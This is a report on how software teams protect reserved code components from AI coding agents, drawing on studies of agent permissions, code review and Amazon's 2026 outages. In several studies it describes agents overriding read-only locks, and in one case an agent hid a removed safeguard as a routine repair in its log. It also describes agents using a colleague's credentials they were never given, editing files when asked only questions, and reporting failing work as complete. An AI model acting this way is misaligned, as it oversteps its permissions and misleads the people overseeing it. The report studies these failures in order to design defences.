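OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar division between the sandbox, which sets where Codex can write and which paths stay protected, and the approval policy, which sets when it must ask for approval. *Permissions* lists three ready-made profiles: one that only reads, one that writes inside the project, and one with no local restrictions, named `:danger-full-access`. Teams can also define their own profiles and make chosen files unreadable while Codex works on the rest.

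Requiring code-owner approval before a merge blocks unapproved changes regardless of the tool that made them or the developer's settings, but only after the agent has done its work. For agents that run automatically in a repository, GitHub also logs network traffic, model requests and tool calls at each boundary, which a rules file alone does not do, so a team can find out what an agent attempted.

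### How often agents change things without a request

An agent can damage a reserved component without intending to break a rule. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built about 7,400 small tasks from 115 real repositories, such as writing one function, moving it to another file, or just running it. They tested four agent tools and compared the files before and after to find changes beyond the request. A language model judged changes to the environment, such as newly installed packages, and agreed with human annotators on 92.5% of a sample.

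| What the agent did without a request | Highest rate for any agent and model | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed an unrelated file while moving, adding or deleting another | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| Changed an existing file when asked only to run or test a function | 30.0% | 8.5% |
| Deleted a file it should have kept, in the file tasks | 24.0% | 12.0% |
| Altered the environment when asked only to run or test a function | 53.0% | 28.0% |

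The models date from 2025, so these rates are probably too high for current agents. The differences between tools are more likely to last. When the task was only to run or test a function, Gemini 2.5 Flash changed existing files in 11.0% of cases with the tool smolagents and in 30.0% with OpenHands. Do and colleagues trace the higher figure to OpenHands' file tool, which can write even when the task only requires reading. The shop could easily guard against this by running the agent in read-only mode when a developer wants it to explain the login code.

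Nobody had told these agents that any file was reserved, so the rates measure carelessness more than disobedience. A code-owner rule would block most such edits to `auth` at the merge. It would not help if an agent deleted a file that the developer had never saved to the repository.

### When an agent meets a locked file

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested what agents do when an action is refused. Invented test scenarios often look artificial, and models that notice may behave better than usual, so Lim and Neo started from 100 real sessions that developers had recorded while using Claude Code on public projects. They cut each session partway through and had another model take over as the agent. A second model played the developer and supplied the results of the agent's commands for up to three more exchanges.

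In one scenario, the task required the agent to change a particular file, but its attempt to save the file failed with a read-only error. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K3 went through all 100 sessions. A judging model then read each result and decided whether the agent had tried to override the lock.

Without a written policy, the three models overrode the read-only setting in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. Lim and Neo then repeated the test with a few lines in the project's instructions telling agents not to edit read-only files or change their permissions.

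| Model | Overrides with no written policy | Overrides with a written policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 87 to 94 of 100 (range for the three models) | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Same range | 0 of 100 |
| Kimi K3 | Same range | 13 of 100 |

Files often become read-only by accident, so the high rates may be less alarming than they look. Restoring a folder from a backup or running an installer with the wrong account can lock files that should be editable. A developer asked to change such a file would often correct the setting and carry on. The error message gives no reason for the refusal, so an agent told to change the file has some grounds for treating the lock as a fault. The models' comments fit this reading, since they wrote of something they needed to "clear" or "fix". OpenAI's agents that weakened their own monitoring had similarly taken routine instructions as permission.

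That explanation doesn't excuse every case. In one session GPT-5.6 Terra correctly identified the lock as a deliberate protection, overrode it, and worked through another sixty messages without telling the user. Each step appeared in its log as a routine repair, so someone skimming the log would think the agent had fixed a file when it had removed a safeguard.

In one of its 13 overrides under the policy, Kimi K3 recognized the rule as "a hard constraint from the project" and then concluded that it needed to work around it. In another, it overrode the lock, then reread the rule and left the file's contents alone. The judge still counted this as an override. The model's developer, Moonshot, had reported that it could be excessively proactive.

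Two scores of zero are encouraging, but with no overrides in 100 sessions, a true rate of up to about 3% is still plausible. If the shop's agents ran into a lock 200 times a month, 3% would mean six overrides.

The setting was also partly artificial, with simulated tool results and a minimal imitation of Claude Code's instructions. The agents were continuing work that a different model had begun. The judge came from the same family as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which may have affected that model's score. A person checked ten of the judge's decisions on locked files. The record was clear enough to settle eight of them, and the person agreed with the judge on all eight.

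Lim and Neo tried two other situations. In the first, the user only asked questions, such as why some code was slow. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. Some of those edits touched only comments or documents, and the person checking the judge's decisions would not have counted them. In the second, a colleague's login details were available for a task the agent could not finish with its own. The models used them in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, though some agents never came across them.

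For the shop, making the `crypto` folder read-only and explaining why in a sentence works far better than only making it read-only. The experiment can't show how well the explanation would work without the lock, because the file was locked in every session.

### How much a written rule changes

Do and colleagues found less benefit from written instructions. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash rules based on common failures, such as advice to inspect the relevant files before acting. The average rate across the eleven kinds of misbehaviour they measured rose from 12.8% to 13.0% with smolagents and fell from 18.2% to 17.0% with OpenHands.

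Do and colleagues had more success when they chose both rules and narrower tools for each task, such as a tool that could change only one function. The rate then fell by 52% to 6.1% with smolagents, and by 32% to 12.3% with OpenHands. OpenHands also kept its general-purpose file editor, so the agent could still make edits that the narrower tools would have prevented. They conclude that better prompting won't solve the problem and that teams have to restrict what the agent can do.

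Differences between the tests could explain their different results. Lim and Neo's rule forbade one action, and the agent encountered the lock just when the rule applied. Advice to understand the code first is much vaguer, and an agent can treat the advice as followed when it has not been. The models in Lim and Neo's test were also about a year newer. A short, specific prohibition is therefore probably more effective than a page of good practice, but nobody has yet compared the two on the same model.

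Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a rules file with a gate directly, and registered the hypotheses and the analysis code before running anything. Three agents took part in this comparison: Claude Code, Codex, and the open-source tool OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Each of them worked on small projects that contained one of four temptations:

- a service that refused a request, next to an alternative marked "do not use"
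- a destructive shortcut
- an instruction planted in material that the agent had to read
- a recommendation to install an invented package

For the first three, a filter between the agent and a mock service blocked and logged forbidden requests. Dhuri switched off the tools' own permission prompts to measure the effect of the file alone.

The agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of 90 runs behind this gate. Three of those runs were among the 45 without a rules file, and two were among the 45 with one. OpenCode made all five attempts, and the gate blocked every request.

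These figures can't show whether the file made a difference. Dhuri planned to run the agents both with and without the gate, but a script error left the gate on in every run with the rules file and every run with no file, so no crossing could succeed in either group. Only the attempts could be compared, and an agent may act differently after reading a refusal from the gate than it would with no gate.

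There were also far too few attempts to tell whether the file had an effect. If it halved the rate from 6.7% to 3.3%, reliably detecting the drop would take roughly 670 runs with the file and 670 without it.

The only runs without a gate used a file of the same length that contained no rules. The same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of those 45 runs, and the service refused three of them. This suggests that there were requests for the gate to block. One result also hints that the rules file mattered. OpenCode used an access token that nobody had given it in all five of its relevant runs without the file. In five runs with the file, no such token reached the service, although the gate stopped one attempt.

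### When an agent follows a rule too well

Dhuri gave the three agents and a fourth, Gemini CLI, a set of ordinary programming tasks and scored their work with tests that the agents couldn't see. Codex passed 99.0% of these tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it, which was Dhuri's clearest result and an unexpected one. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

The cause was one line in the file, which required an idempotency key (a unique label sent with a request so that a program can recognise a repeat) for any operation that a user might retry. Two other lines required agents to implement exactly what the task specified and to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. Codex required keys for operations where the task hadn't mentioned them, so its code rejected the hidden tests' requests, which had no key.

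In 11 of 36 steps, Codex's own tests passed and it reported the work complete, but its code failed more than half of the hidden tests. These failures were not independent, because they came from only four projects and later steps inherited the mistake from earlier ones. When given a file of similar length that contained no rules, Codex passed every hidden test, so the extra text alone was probably not the cause.

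Dhuri acknowledges that Codex's reading was defensible, and the hidden tests reflected Dhuri's own view of the tasks. But if the shop put the same line in its rules file, an agent might start requiring a label that customers' browsers don't send, and nobody could sign in. The agent's own tests would pass, and a reviewer who read only its summary would approve the change. A team that adds a rule for safety should test the agent's work again afterwards, using tests the agent didn't write.

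Dhuri also checked whether the file reduced certain common bugs, but the agents wrote none of them with or without it, so the check could not show a benefit.

### Turning written rules into checks

A team can block an agent from breaking its rules and also tell it why. Sharma's system, ContextCov, uses language models to translate a project's written instructions, which an agent can ignore, into small programs that check the agent's commands and code. If the agent tries a build command that the instructions forbid, ContextCov blocks it with a message that quotes the rule and gives the correct procedure. For rules that need judgement, such as one against a component misusing another's data, a model reviews the change and issues a warning instead of blocking it.

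Sharma tested this on 300 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model. In one version, the agent had only the instructions. In another, a second language model criticised its work, and in the third, it received feedback from the automatic checks. Both kinds of feedback could run for up to five rounds.

| What the agent received | Final changes with no rule violations | Tasks solved |
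|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 67.0% | 53.0% |
| Instructions and a second model's criticism | 50.3% | 52.3% |
| Instructions and automatic checks | 88.3% | 57.3% |

With the checks, the agent solved 22 tasks that it had failed with the instructions alone, and failed 9 that it had previously solved. The average task took about 29% longer. The agent complied less when a second model criticized its work than when it received no criticism, so having one AI comment on another may be a poor way to guard reserved components.

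The compliance figures somewhat overstate the system's performance, because Sharma used the same checks to guide the agent and to score it. An agent that can see which checks it failed and has several chances to correct its work should do better on them. The increase in solved tasks is stronger evidence, because it is based on the projects' own tests. Sharma also had a model write the instruction files from the projects' existing documents. Files people have written and amended over several years may be harder to translate.

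The translation is imperfect too. People who examined 384 of the violations the checks flagged in existing code agreed with about 83% of them. ContextCov is designed to interpret unclear rules strictly, so an instruction to use one package manager blocks the others everywhere, even if whoever wrote it had one folder in mind. The developer can then correct the rule or allow an exception. This strictness is reasonable for a reserved component, but on the rest of the code it might annoy people enough that they switch the checks off.

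Such checks could also catch the second login system in `accounts`, which the shop's folder rules miss, by rejecting any code outside `auth` that reads the stored passwords. The security team would have to own the check. Sharma presents the system as protection against a well-meaning agent's mistakes, not against an attacker, so it can't replace the operating system's restrictions.

### What enforced limits cost

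Restrictions can stop an agent from doing useful work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with Boundary-Bench, which imposes company-style security policies on an existing set of 89 programming tasks. The study ran 12 combinations of model and agent tool three times on each task. The strictest policy allowed network access only to a fixed list of sites, made most of the file system read-only and removed all administrator powers.

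Under that policy, the success rate of every combination fell, by between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest increase in cost. Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success rate, while its cost rose by only 21%. A company that chooses its agent from a public ranking could choose the wrong one, because the rankings usually come from tests without such limits.

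Seven of the tasks required something the policy forbade, so some of the loss was inevitable. On the other 82, the combined success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that drop, 5.6 of the 7.4 points, also appeared under a milder policy that only took away administrator rights.

The losses were also concentrated in tasks where the strict policy ruled out the usual solution. This happened on 32 tasks, and the researchers had to find another solution for them. Success on these tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the 50 tasks whose usual solution still worked, success went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a difference that could easily be chance.

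That is encouraging for a team that wants to reserve a few folders. Boundary-Bench didn't test protected source files, but making `crypto` read-only is a much narrower restriction than the policies it did test, and it should not affect an agent that is changing the colour of a button. The results for the strict policy better indicate how much it would hinder the shop's agents to be cut off from most of the network as well. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the policies hindered agents, not how well the policies would stop an attack.

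The shop should still plan for agents that run into a limit. Agents in Boundary-Bench rarely gave up early. The share of runs that stopped well before the time limit rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%, while more runs used all their time or finished with a wrong answer. On one task repeated 100 times under each condition, the success rate stayed at 84% but the typical cost nearly tripled. A limit on time or spending for each task would keep a blocked agent from running up a large bill.

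Nobody had told those agents about the policy, so each restriction looked to them like an unexplained error, much like the locked file in Lim and Neo's sessions. Dhuri's agents had more information when a service refused them, because the project's documents marked the alternative as forbidden. They ended all 30 of those runs behind the gate by reporting the refusal, with or without the rules file. Their tasks were much simpler than Boundary-Bench's, so the comparison is loose, but it would take the shop very little effort to write down that `crypto` is reserved, who owns it, and that an agent should stop and ask when a task seems to require a change there.

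## How the boundary erodes under deadline pressure

If an agent stops and asks before changing a reserved component, an owner has to answer, and in the weeks before a release owners often don't have time. They can approve changes without reading them, open an emergency bypass and forget to close it, shorten the list of protected components, let colleagues put new work in folders that no rule covers, or let an agent do the approving.

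The evidence for these shortcuts is uneven. Several 2026 surveys suggest that people often approve agents' actions without reading closely. Product documentation shows that agents can approve changes. There is little beyond anecdote to show that bypasses stay open, lists shrink or work moves elsewhere.

### The arithmetic of a review queue

Suppose the identity team can review 10 changes to `auth` a day. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from a change's arrival to the end of its review:

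average time in days = 1 / (10 − arrivals per day)

At 8 arrivals a day, the average is half a day. At 9.5 it is two days, so a 19% rise in arrivals makes people wait four times as long. At 12 the formula no longer applies, because two more changes arrive each day than the team can review. After 20 working days, about 40 changes are waiting.

The wait rises so steeply because reviewers can't save up idle time. If nothing arrives on Tuesday morning, they can't use those hours to review the seven changes that arrive in the afternoon. A team that is busy 95% of the time has very little time to catch up.

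The formula assumes that the team handles a single queue in order, that changes arrive independently at random, that most reviews are short and a few are very long (an exponential distribution), and that the arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the queue to settle. Real teams break all of these assumptions. If every review took the same time, the averages would be 0.3 days at 8 arrivals and just over one day at 9.5. If agents opened pull requests in bursts, the averages would be higher. But at 12 arrivals the queue grows in all of these cases.

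The formula also leaves out rework, which adds to careful owners' workload. If the identity team sends back one submission in five and the agent always resubmits, each change needs 1.25 reviews on average, compared with one if the team approved everything. With rework, eight new changes a day use up all 10 daily reviews, and the queue never reaches a stable length.

The backlog from a short rush can also take a while to clear. If arrivals rise from 8 to 12 changes a day for the ten working days before a release, about 20 unreviewed changes pile up. When arrivals fall back to 8, the team can review only two more changes a day than come in, so it needs roughly ten more working days to catch up.

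Suppose the team's 10 reviews take eight hours of work in total, or 48 minutes each. Faced with 12 arrivals a day, it has these choices:

| What the team does | Arrivals a day | Reviews a day | Average time to clear a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 10 | Keeps growing |
| Adds reviewers | 12 | 14 | Half a day |
| Limits how many changes agents may open | 8 | 10 | Half a day |
| Reserves less, so that a third of the changes skip the queue | 8 | 10 | Half a day |
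| Spends 34 minutes on each change instead of 48 | 12 | 14 | Half a day |

A manager who looks only at waiting times can't distinguish the last four rows. Of those four, only reading faster needs no budget or announcement, so an owner can start doing it at any time.

Few teams have eight hours a day for review. *Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (Dorner, Thode and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 developers at SAP, Ericsson, JetBrains, Gradle and a large European bank. The median developer spent about three hours a week on review, so the identity team's 40 hours would require about 13 such developers. Forty-seven percent expected to spend more time on review in five years, and 23% expected to spend less. Several predicted that AI would give them far more code to read.

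### Approving without reading

Developers approve an agent's work at two points. While working, the agent asks for permission for actions such as running a command or, under the shop's ask rule, editing `auth`. Later, somebody approves the pull request. Wu, Wermke and colleagues asked 203 users of coding agents about both in August and September 2026 (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026).

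Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. This difference could easily be due to chance. The types of action included changes to deployment and production settings, and destructive commands. Of all respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents' code.

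Knowing the risks didn't seem to make people more careful. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving six of the seven types of action less carefully than others did. So the shop can't assume that its identity team will read approval prompts closely just because it works on login code.

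These are volunteers' descriptions of their own habits. The researchers also discarded 380 of 583 submissions, most of them because people finished implausibly fast.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% believed they read them carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

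Practitioners in this study said that time pressure affects how closely they oversee an agent, along with trust, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. This evidence about deadlines is fairly direct, but self-reported. A better test would have two groups of owners review the same changes, some with planted faults, and give one group half the time.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that users review carelessly, because a careful reader would also approve 93% of the prompts if 93% were harmless. An experiment by Yan, which they summarise, is more worrying. Its 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions in which the agent overstepped.

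Some approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

In the real Claude Code sessions in *SWE-chat* (2026), however, users interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their prompts. They corrected it about as often when it wrote all the code, yet that code introduced 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote together. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a user can easily notice that an agent has built the wrong button and still miss a security hole.

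### What an approval proves

An approval shows that someone with the right to approve a change did so, but not whether they read it. In *Where Accountability Lives*, Farrag and Saber (2026) examined how far this gap extends in 121 documents about coding agents. They collected the product documentation for GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, the platform controls that apply to agents' changes, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They compared the documents at nine points in the work, from assigning a task to deployment.

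Several providers' terms require the user to check the agent's output. Farrag and Saber found no record at any of the nine points that would show whether the user had checked it. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that somebody submitted a review but not whether they approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps that log for 180 days.

It is hard to prove from documents that something doesn't exist. Later readers refuted five of the study's eight other claims that the documentation lacked something. The finding about missing records held up when others reread the pages, but Farrag and Saber advise readers to weigh it against that failure rate. They also studied what companies publish, so a team's unpublished records may be better.

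Long before coding agents, an approval was weak evidence that the reviewer had read the code. Farrag and Saber summarise the older research. At Microsoft, Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments and found that 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. Czerwonka and colleagues found that about 15% of comments pointed out possible defects and at least 50% concerned maintainability. At Google, Sadowski and colleagues found that more than 80% of changes went through at most one round of comments and that developers committed 70% within a day of sending them for review.

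Across three open-source projects, McIntosh and colleagues found more defects after release in components whose changes had received little participation in review. This is a correlation, but it fits the common view that review helps when people take part in it. Quick reviews may also mean that the changes were small and good.

Newer counts cover agents' pull requests. According to Farrag and Saber, Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 by hand from 9,799 that people had reviewed. Of the merged requests, 15.4% showed explicit reviewer involvement and 5.5% showed no visible interaction, while 33.1% of the rejected ones showed no reason for the decision. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Gao and colleagues in which pull requests with an AI co-author merged faster than human-only ones and received fewer recorded comments and reviews. None of this proves neglect, since a reviewer can read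 a change closely and write nothing. But if the shop's login code fails, it may be impossible to find out whether the owner who approved the change had read it.

### When an agent approves

A team that can't keep up with its review queue can also let an agent approve some of the changes. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and coding agents, documents a product that does this. An administrator sets the highest risk level the agent may approve. The product scores each pull request, approves those within the limit that meet the customer's criteria, and leaves riskier ones to people. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has flagged something for a person to look at. Cursor states that the product doesn't replace a full code review.

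Farrag and Saber point out that Cursor's terms make the customer responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Here, though, Cursor's own product evaluates them and records the result as an approval. GitHub announced a similar setting for Copilot sixteen days after Farrag and Saber had collected their documents. GitHub's audit log has a field that marks AI agents, but they found no page confirming that the mark would appear when Cursor's agent approves through a team's shared account. An agent with approval rights in Cursor can also dismiss reviews, including a person's objection.

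Bots have approved and merged routine updates for years, but they follow fixed rules, such as accepting a minor new version of a package if the tests pass. Cursor's agent instead judges the content of each change. One developer in Dorner and colleagues' survey doubted that AI could both write and review code, because "the AI doesn't catch the mistake because it generated it". Farrag and Saber's documents can't confirm or refute that opinion, since they describe what the product may do but don't report how many faults it misses.

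This could be a good trade for the shop's `ui` folder, because it would free people to read changes to `auth`. The risk is that the limit is easy to raise. The night before a release, someone facing thirty waiting changes can raise it from low to medium, and the queue may be gone by morning. If nobody lowers it again, the agent will keep approving changes that an owner used to read.

### Bypasses, shorter lists and moved work

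Most controls that force a check are easy to bypass. Farrag and Saber identified 15 such controls, and 13 are optional, can be switched off, or let some people bypass them. A team can create a permanent exemption by following the installation instructions. If a rule stops GitHub's agent from opening pull requests, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the list of accounts that may bypass it. Cursor's merge queue needs permission to push changes or to bypass the relevant merge restrictions.

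Emergency bypasses are harder to study. At the shop, one might begin on a Friday evening when payments fail. The head of the platform team exempts the deployment account from review, and a fix goes live ten minutes later. On Monday nobody remembers the exemption. The coding agent uses the same account, so its changes to `deploy` now merge without anyone's approval. Engineers will probably recognize this, but there seem to be no published figures on how often it happens or how long such exemptions last.

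There is just as little evidence on shrinking lists, and some shrinking is sensible. The security team might remove a file from the list because an agent now handles it well or to meet a release deadline, and the edit to CODEOWNERS would look the same either way. A researcher could test for erosion by comparing the dates of such edits with release dates across many public repositories, which keep the file's history.

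Moving work out of the reserved component leaves even less trace. A developer who knows that changes to `auth` take two days to clear might put the new "remember this device" code in `lib`, where any engineer can approve it. This breaks no rule, and the developer may honestly think `lib` is the better place. The login system then depends on code that its owners never agreed to, much as it did when an agent changed the shared clock. The only evidence for this mechanism is anecdote and the obvious incentive.

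### Amazon's outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to Financial Times reporting cited in Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026). On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, and Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders. On 5 March, an outage of about six hours kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices, and Amazon reportedly lost 6.3 million orders. These figures come from internal documents that several outlets described, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*.

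Amazon reportedly responded with 90 days of restrictions on about 335 systems that directly affect customers. Engineers had to document each change in an internal tool, get it past automated reliability checks and have two people review it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

The Financial Times also reported a rule specific to AI. According to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), Treadwell's email said junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior colleagues to sign off on their AI-assisted changes. Roytburg adds that an internal document first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting.

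Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Some commentary, including Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, still treats the sign-off rule as fact.

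Amazon's denial doesn't contradict the reports of the 90-day restrictions, which applied to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, is sarcastic about the distinction between AI that writes bad code and AI that gives bad advice. The distinction matters for reserved components, though, because requiring people to write critical code would not have stopped an engineer from following bad advice.

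The larger outage may be better evidence of erosion. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that internal documents traced the 5 March outage to a production change deployed without the formal documentation and approval process. If that is right, Amazon already had a suitable procedure, and the 90 days were partly an attempt to make people follow it.

Staffing may also have played a part. Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). Amazon disputes that the cuts caused more outages. In the queue model, losing reviewers has much the same effect as adding changes to review.

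Amazon had also tightened its rules after an earlier, December 2025 incident at its cloud business that involved its coding tool Kiro. Amazon said the incident had little impact and that misconfigured access controls can cause trouble with any developer tool. It still made peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

No public account seems to explain how the 90-day restrictions ended or whether they reduced outages. In October 2026, Amazon published a memo to its engineers about their role. *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the memo followed the closure of an internal leaderboard of AI use, on which some employees had been "tokenmaxxing", or using AI to raise their scores. The memo, introduced in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), calls measures such as AI use and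 the number of code changes and reviews "deeply flawed". It warns that using them as targets could raise costs and make software more complex, but adds that they still correlate well with the results Amazon cares about.

That warning applies to reserved components. If the shop rewards its identity team for completing more reviews, it encourages the team to skim.

### What might slow the erosion

Reserving fewer components has the best support, mainly because it frees up owners' time. If the shop takes routine version updates out of the component owners' queue, they have more time for changes to how customers sign in. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites a similar result from Anthropic, which reports that Claude Code users saw 84% fewer permission prompts when the tool automatically approved actions inside a sandbox. Somebody still has to configure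 the sandbox correctly, and the figure doesn't measure whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Replacing approvals with rules that users write in advance looks less promising. In Yan's experiment, such rules stopped less overreach than approving actions one at a time or having a model review them. People may not foresee what an agent will try, so the shop should test its rules on past changes before relying on them.

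Showing owners what a change does may also help. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the changed lines approved four types of risky action less often. These included edits to deployment settings and destructive commands. The reason may simply be that careful people both inspect changes and reject risky actions, but displaying the changed lines beside the approval button takes very little effort.

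Expiring bypasses have no comparable evidence behind them, but they don't depend on someone remembering to close them after the emergency. The shop could require a name, a reason and an end time for each exemption, and run a nightly script to remove expired ones. An owner would then review whatever merged while the exemption was active. A bad emergency fix could still get through, but the exemption wouldn't still cover the agent's work months later.

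Auditing overrides takes little work but is apparently rare. Only 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents logged or audited agents' actions. Each month, the shop could list new exemptions, merges without the usual approval, edits to CODEOWNERS, changes to an agent's approval limit, and large pull requests that an owner approved within minutes. It should save the relevant entries from GitHub's audit log, because about half of them would be gone by the time of a yearly audit. An owner may approve a large pull request quickly because they followed the work from the start, so a fast approval doesn't prove carelessness.

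A second owner could check whether changes are being read before approval by picking ten approved changes at random each month and asking whoever approved them to explain what they do. If owners were approving a fifth of changes without reading them, a sample of ten would include at least one such change about 89% of the time. An owner might bluff through the explanation, but knowing they could be asked for one gives them a reason to read the changes.

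The shop could also decide, before the next release, what to delay when the queue gets too long. For example, once ten changes to `auth` are waiting, agents could stop opening new ones until the owners catch up. The release might slip by a few days, which a manager will accept more easily in a quiet month than on the night before the launch.

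## Whether owners can understand code that depends on AI-written code

More time to read changes helps owners only if they can understand them. The shop's identity team may have written every line of `auth` by hand and still not know what happens when a customer signs in, because `auth` calls functions in `lib` that an agent wrote and nobody read closely.

Understanding is hard to measure directly, but a team can check what an owner can do. For example, the owner of code that manages login sessions should be able to predict what customers will see if the database stops responding, and explain why a session lasts thirty minutes rather than a day. They should also be able to find out why someone stayed signed in too long, and add a "remember this device" option without breaking anything. People can have some of these abilities without the others. With good tests, a newcomer might change the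 code safely without knowing why much of it is there.

### Naur's argument

Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is the knowledge that programmers build up, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the world, justify how the code is written, and see how a new requirement resembles something the program already does.

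His main example is a compiler that one group of programmers wrote and a second group set out to extend for another computer. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation and the original programmers' advice. In several major cases they still proposed patches that would have ruined the design, although the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The original group spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without that advice. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

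In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running for years, and its death becomes apparent only when someone requests a change that nobody can make intelligently. By that standard, code that an agent wrote and nobody studied is dead from the start. The identity team holds a theory of `auth`, but that theory includes assumptions about how `lib` behaves that no person has ever checked.

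Naur offers thin evidence for his conclusion that rebuilding a theory from documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He relies on Ryle's philosophy and two cases, which he saw himself or heard about from people involved. Yet programmers do take over old code from strangers, however slowly and unhappily. His weaker claim, that the text leaves out much of what its authors knew, is easier to accept.

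Naur thought that when the team that understood a program had disbanded, a new team should usually discard the program and solve the problem afresh, which he expected to cost no more than reviving it. Agents make the rewriting very cheap, but if an agent does it, the team gets new code and still lacks the understanding of the program that Naur called a theory.

### The library analogy

Programmers routinely rely on code they have never read. The identity team has probably never looked inside Node.js, the operating system or the compiler that built them, but people still consider the team qualified to own the login code. Programmers work from interfaces, which describe what code accepts and returns. Schluntz's comparison of agents with compilers is based on the same practice.

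How well the analogy holds depends on what the dependency is like:

| | An established library | A function an agent wrote for the shop last week |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | Numbered versions, with notes on what changed | May change whenever somebody asks for an unrelated feature |
| Documentation | Usually covers errors and limits | Often a name and a comment by the same agent |
| Number of users | Thousands or more, who run into faults and report them | One shop |
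| Someone to ask | Maintainers, and years of answered questions | The agent, or the developer who requested the function |

Most code that a colleague writes for the shop also does badly on these tests, because it has one user, few notes and no version number. The main difference is that the identity team can ask the colleague why the function works as it does, at least until the colleague leaves.

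An agent can often fix its own code when someone asks. In the pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues followed, most repairs to an agent's changes were opened by the same agent, while people opened 89.1% of the repairs to human changes. But "the same agent" here means the same product, so a Copilot session counts even if it has no record of why an earlier session chose a particular design.

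Giving `lib` numbered versions, written interfaces and an owner would close some of the gap. Numbered versions would also have kept the clock edit out of the login code. The identity team could also wait a little before accepting a new version, since half of the repairs that arrived within 30 days of an agent's merge came in the first week. But waiting works only if somebody else uses the new version in the meantime, and a shop can't supply thousands of users.

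### When an interface leaks

An interface is enough when the caller needs only the returned value and that value depends only on what the caller passed in. For example, the identity team does not need to know how a function turns 1250 pence into "£12.50". The interface may not be enough when the caller also depends on how the function handles errors, how long it takes, or what it shares with other code.

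Suppose the identity team writes this rule by hand, to stop strangers from guessing passwords:

```ts
// auth/login.ts, written by the identity team
import { failedAttempts } from "../lib/attempts";

export async function mayTryPassword(customer) {
  return (await failedAttempts(customer.id)) < 5;
}
```

An agent wrote the function it calls:

```ts
// lib/attempts.ts, written by an agent
// Returns the number of wrong passwords in the last hour.
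export async function failedAttempts(id) {
  try {
    return await attemptsDatabase.countFailures(id);
  } catch {
    return 0;   // keep the page working
  }
}
```

The comment above the function is accurate only while the database of failed attempts works. If the database stops responding, the function returns 0, and a stranger can keep guessing. An attacker can therefore remove the limit by overloading the database. Nothing in `auth` looks wrong, and a type checker will accept 0 because it checks only that the function returns a number.

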